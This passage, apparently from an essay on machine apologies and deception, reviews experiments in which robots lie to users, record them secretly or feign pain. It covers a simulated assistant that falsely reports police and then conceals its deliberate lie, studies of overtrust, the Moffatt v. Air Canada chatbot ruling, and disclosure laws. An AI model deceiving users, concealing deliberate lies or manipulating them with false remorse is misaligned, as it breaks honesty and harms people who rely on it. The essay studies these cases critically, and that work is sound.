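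This makes the test hard for a manufacturer to apply, since it sells the same robot to both families. Sharkey and Sharkey respond by putting the burden of proof on manufacturers and sellers, as drug regulation does. They suggest prohibiting robots for sensitive uses, such as caring for babies, young children or vulnerable older people, unless there is convincing evidence that the robots benefit those people. They also hold developers and sellers partly responsible for false beliefs they should have foreseen. One of their examples is Cozmo, a robot marketed as having "real emotions".

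They concede that some of the dangers are speculative, because nobody could ethically raise children with only robots as companions to see what happens. But a company could gather the evidence they ask for with a less extreme study. It could compare homes where the robot apologises for missed reminders with homes where it only reports them, and count visits from relatives and missed pills.

### What people find deceptive

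In an experiment reported in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), 498 people each read one of three stories based on Danaher's categories. They rated the robot's behaviour and could name anybody else who had acted deceptively:

| What the robot did | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Thought only the robot was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
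| Lied to an elderly woman about her dead husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| Secretly recorded people while working as a housekeeper | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |
| Expressed pain while moving a heavy object | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |

Danaher's view that hidden-state deception is the worst kind fits these ratings well. But people also disapproved of the display of pain and found it about as deceptive as the lie, though Danaher would usually not call such a display deception.

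The stories differed in too many other ways to show which kind of deception people mind most. For example, many participants thought the lie protected the woman from distress, but few could justify the recording. Displaying pain also differs from displaying remorse. A robot that groans while lifting a box may seem to want sympathy, whereas one that apologises at least appears concerned about somebody else.

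The last column is relevant to Kureha's argument. When the robot recorded people, most participants accused somebody else as well as the robot, usually the owner of the property. When it expressed pain, three-quarters named only the robot, although a person must have designed it to express pain. People may be more likely to blame someone besides the robot when they can see who profits from its behaviour. If so, the people responsible for a robot's displays of emotion are especially likely to go unnoticed, because it is less obvious who gains.

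### A robot that lied about the police

In *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested apologies for a deliberate lie. They recruited 341 people online and 20 in person for a driving simulation. Each participant had to rush a friend to hospital and read that the friend would die if the journey took too long. As the drive began, a robotic assistant reported that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised staying under the 20 mph speed limit.

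There were no police. At the hospital, the participant asked the assistant why it had given false information, and received one of five replies:

| Reply | Admitted the lie |
|---|---|
| "I am sorry that I deceived you." | Yes |
| An apology "from the bottom of my heart" and a plea for forgiveness | Yes |
| An apology explaining that it lied because it feared the participant would drive recklessly | Yes |
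| "I am sorry." | No |
| No apology, only a statement that the participant had arrived | No |

Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before the drive and again after the reply. None of the replies fully restored their trust, but the plain "I am sorry" did significantly better than the others. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the one that explained the assistant's reasons did best, better than the most remorseful one.

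The plain apology probably worked best because it didn't reveal that the assistant had misled participants on purpose. They already knew that the information was false, but most people expect a machine to make errors and don't expect it to lie, so "I am sorry" let them go on assuming that a sensor had failed. The other three apologies revealed the deliberate deception, which turned an apparent competence violation into an integrity violation.

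The experiment also didn't compare apologies for the same known offence. Three groups learned about the lie from the apology, while the fourth received only an apology. The low trust after a confession may therefore be a sensible reaction to learning about the lie, and not to the act of confessing. Researchers could separate the two by first telling everybody about the lie and then varying the apology.

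In Danaher's terms, the plain apology is hidden-state deception, because it conceals the assistant's ability to mislead people deliberately. It regained trust that participants would have withheld if they had known the truth. A company that tested apologies only by asking customers how much they trusted its product afterwards would choose this one, even if nobody there intended to deceive them.

The stakes were imaginary, and the questionnaire measured self-reported trust. The participants could also have been wrong to blame the robot alone, since a human had written everything it said, including the lie.

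### When people trust a machine too much

The drive also showed how readily people obeyed the assistant. Of those who took part in person, 45% never broke the speed limit, and some explained that the robot probably knew more about the situation than they did. People with the assistant were 3.5 times as likely to stay under the limit as people who drove without it. This isn't clear evidence of overtrust, because it would be reasonable to slow down if a human passenger saw police ahead, although a passenger would normally have to point to a police car.

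In a better-known experiment, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided people to a room before the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The robot had not apologised, so overtrust doesn't require a display of remorse. Such a display may make overtrust worse if it weakens the little doubt that a failure leaves.

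Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, are concerned about a robot that accidentally injures a child, then apologises and promises to do better. The child may trust the robot again even if nobody has repaired it. Preschool children are particularly vulnerable because they may not clearly separate fiction from reality, as their imaginary friends suggest. A four-year-old may think the robot has learned its lesson, whereas an adult can treat its remorse as part of a game.

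Children also rarely decide whether a robot is safe to use. *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (2018), by the same researchers, extends the concern to parents and other caregivers. If a robot's apology impresses the parents as well, perhaps no one will ask for an inspection.

A display of remorse can also make people rely on a machine less. After hurting a child, a robot could say, "I hurt you, and that was wrong. I'm going to stay still until a nurse has checked me." The apology would comfort the child and alert an adult, and anybody could test it by watching whether the robot moved.

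Some evidence suggests that cautious wording reduces reliance on AI. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This gives designers a reason to let chatbots keep using "I".

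Expressing uncertainty is different from expressing remorse, though, and people in the experiment still accepted some wrong answers. A warning is also useful only if the machine gives it selectively. If a robot calls a nurse for an inspection every time it lifts someone, the nurse will probably stop coming.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who should pay for what the airline's website chatbot said. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip.

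Moffatt bought his tickets, travelled and applied, and Air Canada refused to pay. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not repay the money he had lost. It offered him a $200 coupon, which he turned down.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

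Air Canada made the same mistake in its argument that Kureha fears people will make when a robot apologises. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how the law can keep a company responsible whatever its chatbot says. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation. Copilot's user, who didn't say what the bad advice was about, would have had much more trouble proving a claim.

An apology from the chatbot would have done little to help Moffatt's case. Under British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006, an apology made by or on behalf of someone is not an admission of liability, and courts cannot consider it when deciding who was at fault. The law is meant to let people apologise without fear of a lawsuit. It also lets a company have its chatbot apologise with almost no legal risk, which makes the apology weaker evidence that the company accepts blame.

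California addressed the "separate entity" argument in a law known as AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant was legally at fault.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects that damage property or cause injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost $130 through a chatbot's bad advice would have to rely on other law.

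### Rules on disclosure and companion chatbots

Other rules are meant to prevent deception before anyone suffers a loss. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The care robot is obviously a robot, so it would satisfy this rule without disclosing that it feels no remorse.

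Since February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or a disability, with similar effects. The Act's rules on "emotion recognition" are less relevant because they concern machines that infer people's emotions, not machines that display emotion.

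A company might break these rules if its robot used tearful apologies to stop confused old people from cancelling an expensive contract. A single false "I feel terrible" would probably not break them, because the harm would be too small.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

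The law defines companion chatbots partly by their human-like features and their ability to meet social needs, so displays of emotion can help bring a product under it. But the law doesn't restrict apologies or require them to be accurate. It also excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service, such as Air Canada's.

Sharkey and Sharkey doubted in 2020 that constant reminders would stop people from becoming attached to robots. A child can know that a chatbot isn't human and still believe that it is sorry. Disclosure corrects the belief that a machine is human, but the machine's display of remorse may still have most of its effect, since many people respond socially to machines they know to be machines.

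China's rules come closest to regulating the display itself. Its interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft prohibited "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and false promises that seriously affect their behaviour. It also required services to remind users that they were talking to AI, including after two hours of continuous use.

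A chatbot that begged a lonely user not to leave, and promised changes it could not make, might well break rules like these. But the rules concern the effect on users, so a company could still let its chatbot express regret if that misled nobody into a bad decision.

In practice, ordinary liability law may apply more easily to a machine's assurances than to its expressions of feeling. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him false information, he reasonably relied on it, and he lost money. If the chatbot had apologised for a wrong booking and falsely added, "I've corrected it now", a passenger who missed a flight as a result could make much the same claim. Suing over "I feel terrible about this" would be much harder, because few people would lose money by believing it.
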